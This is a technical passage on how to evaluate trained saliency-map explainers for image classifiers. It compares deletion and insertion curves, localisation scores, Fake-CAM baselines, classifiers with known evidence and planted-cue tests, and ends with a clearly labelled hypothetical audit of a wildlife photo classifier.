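According to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), avoiding retraining saves about 99% of the computation. I would give remove-and-retrain low priority for testing an explainer of one particular classifier, because it takes a lot of computation and mostly measures how much information the images contain about the labels.

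### Deletion and insertion with several replacement images

Deletion and insertion curves use the original classifier, so they avoid the main problem with remove-and-retrain. However, an explainer may have learned artifacts that work only with the replacement image it was trained on, so the test should use at least black, grey and blurred replacements, including one the explainer was not trained on.

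The choice of protocol can reverse a comparison. Schinagl and colleagues' main comparison used all the ImageNet validation images and three replacement images. TIS did better than MDA, with an insertion score minus deletion score of 0.496 against 0.456. Schinagl and colleagues then followed MDA's own protocol, which uses 5,000 photographs that the classifier recognises with high confidence, a blur adapted to each image for insertion, and black for deletion. Under that protocol, MDA did better, with 0.624 against 0.565.

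Scores are harder to interpret when the explainer was trained to optimise them, as AHA was. Testing on new images can show whether the explainer has memorised its training set, but not whether it exploits weaknesses in the scores. Checking for that requires a test that removes evidence differently, such as ROAD, on which AHA also did well.

A control trained without access to the classifier is just as important. One option is to train the same explainer architecture to find objects from labels alone and score its maps on the same classifier. If these maps score as well as the real explainer's, the scores aren't evidence that the explainer has learned anything specific to the classifier.

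### Why localisation is a poor judge

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* gives an example in which a perfect map of the evidence can't locate the object. Photographs of ducks usually contain a lot of water and only a little of the ducks' feet, so a patch of water can be stronger evidence for "duck" than a patch showing a foot. A map that correctly scores patches by evidence then gives the water a higher score than the feet, so any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

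Zhang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 classifier show that localisation is only weakly related to other measures. Their table includes Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless map that marks every pixel except one in the corner.

| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Localisation error (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 54.0 | 28.1 | 50.7 |
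| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 65.8 | 14.7 | 66.3 |
| Fong and colleagues' search | 38.1 | 66.6 | 15.0 | 70.7 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 64.8 | 19.7 | 62.0 |

Fake-CAM has the lowest localisation error, although it gives the same map for every image. Among the three real methods, average drop ranges from 1.5 to 38.1 while localisation error varies by less than two points. Opti-CAM's average drop is low partly because the method maximises the class score of the masked image. The table still supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that localisation and interpretability don't necessarily go together.

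Average drop is no better as the only test, since Fake-CAM beats every real method on it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) introduced Fake-CAM to make this point. Zhang and colleagues add average gain, a measure that rewards masks for raising the classifier's confidence. Fake-CAM scores 1.6 on average gain, and Opti-CAM scores 68.8. However, average gain also rewards maps that leave out the evidence against a class.

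Zhang and colleagues' experiment with object boxes helps explain the mismatch. Keeping only the area outside the box raised a VGG-16 classifier's confidence in 16.3% of photographs, while keeping only the area inside raised it in 9.2%. A map that accurately describes this classifier would often have to mark areas outside the box.

Comparisons between localisation scores also need care, because much of the progress reported before *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* came from differences in tuning and cut-offs. That paper gives six methods the same number of true boxes for tuning, tries 30 random settings for each and uses the best cut-off for every method. Under these conditions, none of the five methods published after class activation mapping clearly improved on it. On ImageNet, class activation mapping had an average box accuracy of 62.4%, compared with 48.9% for a blob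 in the centre of every image and 65.6% for a network trained directly on ten boxes per class.

Localisation is still a reasonable test if the goal is to find objects. For an explainer, a high localisation error is a reason to look at the maps, but a low error is not evidence that the explainer describes its classifier faithfully.

### Classifiers with known evidence

The most convincing tests use a classifier when we already know which parts of the image it can use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a VGG-16 classifier with the relevant weights fixed at zero so that it can't use the bottom 54 rows of a 224 by 224 image. It still recognised 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, against 71.5% for a version without the restriction. They then made images with two objects of the same class, one of which was in the bottom 54 rows.

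Any marks in that strip are wrong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the strip's share of the map's overall strength, which would be about 49% for a completely uniform map. On one set of images, Grad-CAM scored 22.7% and Opti-CAM 32.7%. HiResCAM, which weights each position separately, scored 0%. Grad-CAM passes the parameter randomisation test, so this experiment detects a failure that that test misses.

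The experiment covered only CAM methods, but its results suggest how trained explainers might behave. L-CAM also gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, so it would probably mark the hidden object too. An explainer with its own encoder could learn to leave the strip empty, because marking it adds to the area penalty and never changes the classifier's output. If it marked the hidden object anyway, the mark could only come from what the explainer had learned about objects.

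A planted cue tests the opposite ability, which is finding unexpected evidence. Bhalla and colleagues give a good quantitative example with a noise patch on X-rays, but their method fits a mask to each image instead of training an explainer. Schinagl and colleagues tested a trained explainer with a white circle on sunglasses, but they show the results only as pictures, and the explainer had been trained against a different classifier. The clearest numbers for trained explainers come from the artificial data on which REAL-X always selected the known switch and L2X often missed it. Those experiments tested how well the explainers found evidence for a label, not how well they described an existing image classifier.

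A network can find a planted cue without using a classifier. VA-GAN located the squares in its synthetic images very accurately by comparing the two groups of images. To rule this out, a test needs two classifiers that use different evidence in the same images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* runs such a test on gradient methods. It trains one classifier to recognise the digit in each image and another to recognise a shape beside it, and the maps highlight the object that each classifier was trained to recognise.

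The same design would work well for trained explainers. One would train a separate explainer for each classifier, using the same images, backbone and settings, and measure how much of each map falls on the correct object. An explainer that had learned only which objects stand out would produce similar maps for both classifiers, so it could not do well on both. One would also need to check that the classifiers rely on the intended evidence, for example by changing the digit while leaving the shape alone.

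An explainer that finds a planted cue may still miss a natural shortcut, which is usually harder to find. For example, a backbone that can detect a white circle may miss a faint scanner artifact. The planted cue should therefore resemble the kind of shortcut the user is worried about.

### An illustrative audit

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. A wildlife agency uses a frozen classifier to sort photographs by species. The explainer has a separate pretrained backbone and was trained with blur as the replacement image. Its maps outline the animals neatly, and the agency wants to know whether they describe the classifier.

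For the planted-cue test, the agency trains two new classifiers. The first learns from images in which a small circle appears only on foxes. The second learns from images in which it appears equally often on every species, so the circle doesn't help identify the species. The agency then trains an explainer for each classifier, using the same images for both, in which only the foxes have circles.

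| Test | Result | Result that would indicate a failure | Failure that the test looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to maps from an explainer retrained for a classifier with shuffled labels | 0.12 | About 0.85, as for two explainers of the same classifier | The maps ignore the classifier |
| Insertion minus deletion with blur, grey and black | 0.46, 0.44, 0.43 | High with blur and near zero with the others | The masks rely on artifacts that work only with blur |
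| "Polar bear" probability when polar bear masks are applied to photographs of other species | 0.02 | Well above the 0.01 for the same photographs unmasked | The shape of the mask conveys the class |
| Share of the map on the circle, for the classifier that uses it and the one that doesn't | 64% and 3% | Similar shares for both | The explainer marks what stands out in the images |
| "Polar bear" probability after removing the marked region | 0.71 | Still high | The map leaves out evidence |

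The first four results are good. The maps depend on the classifier, hold up with different replacement images and don't seem to convey the class through their shape. The explainer can also find an unexpected cue when the classifier relies on it. These results don't prove that every map is right, but they make the most serious failures unlikely.

The classifier gives "polar bear" an average probability of 0.90 on the intact polar bear photographs. When the agency removes the marked bears, leaving only the snow around them, the probability falls only to 0.71. When it keeps only the bears, the probability is 0.86. The maps correctly mark the bear as sufficient, but they don't show that the snow is usually enough too. A localisation test would not have revealed this, since a neat outline of the bear gets an excellent score.

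The agency gives the masked-out term more weight and retrains the explainer. The new maps mark both the bear and the snow, and removing the marked region lowers the probability to 0.06. The agency also runs a per-image search on a few hundred photographs, including some the classifier gets wrong, to look for other evidence the explainer leaves out.
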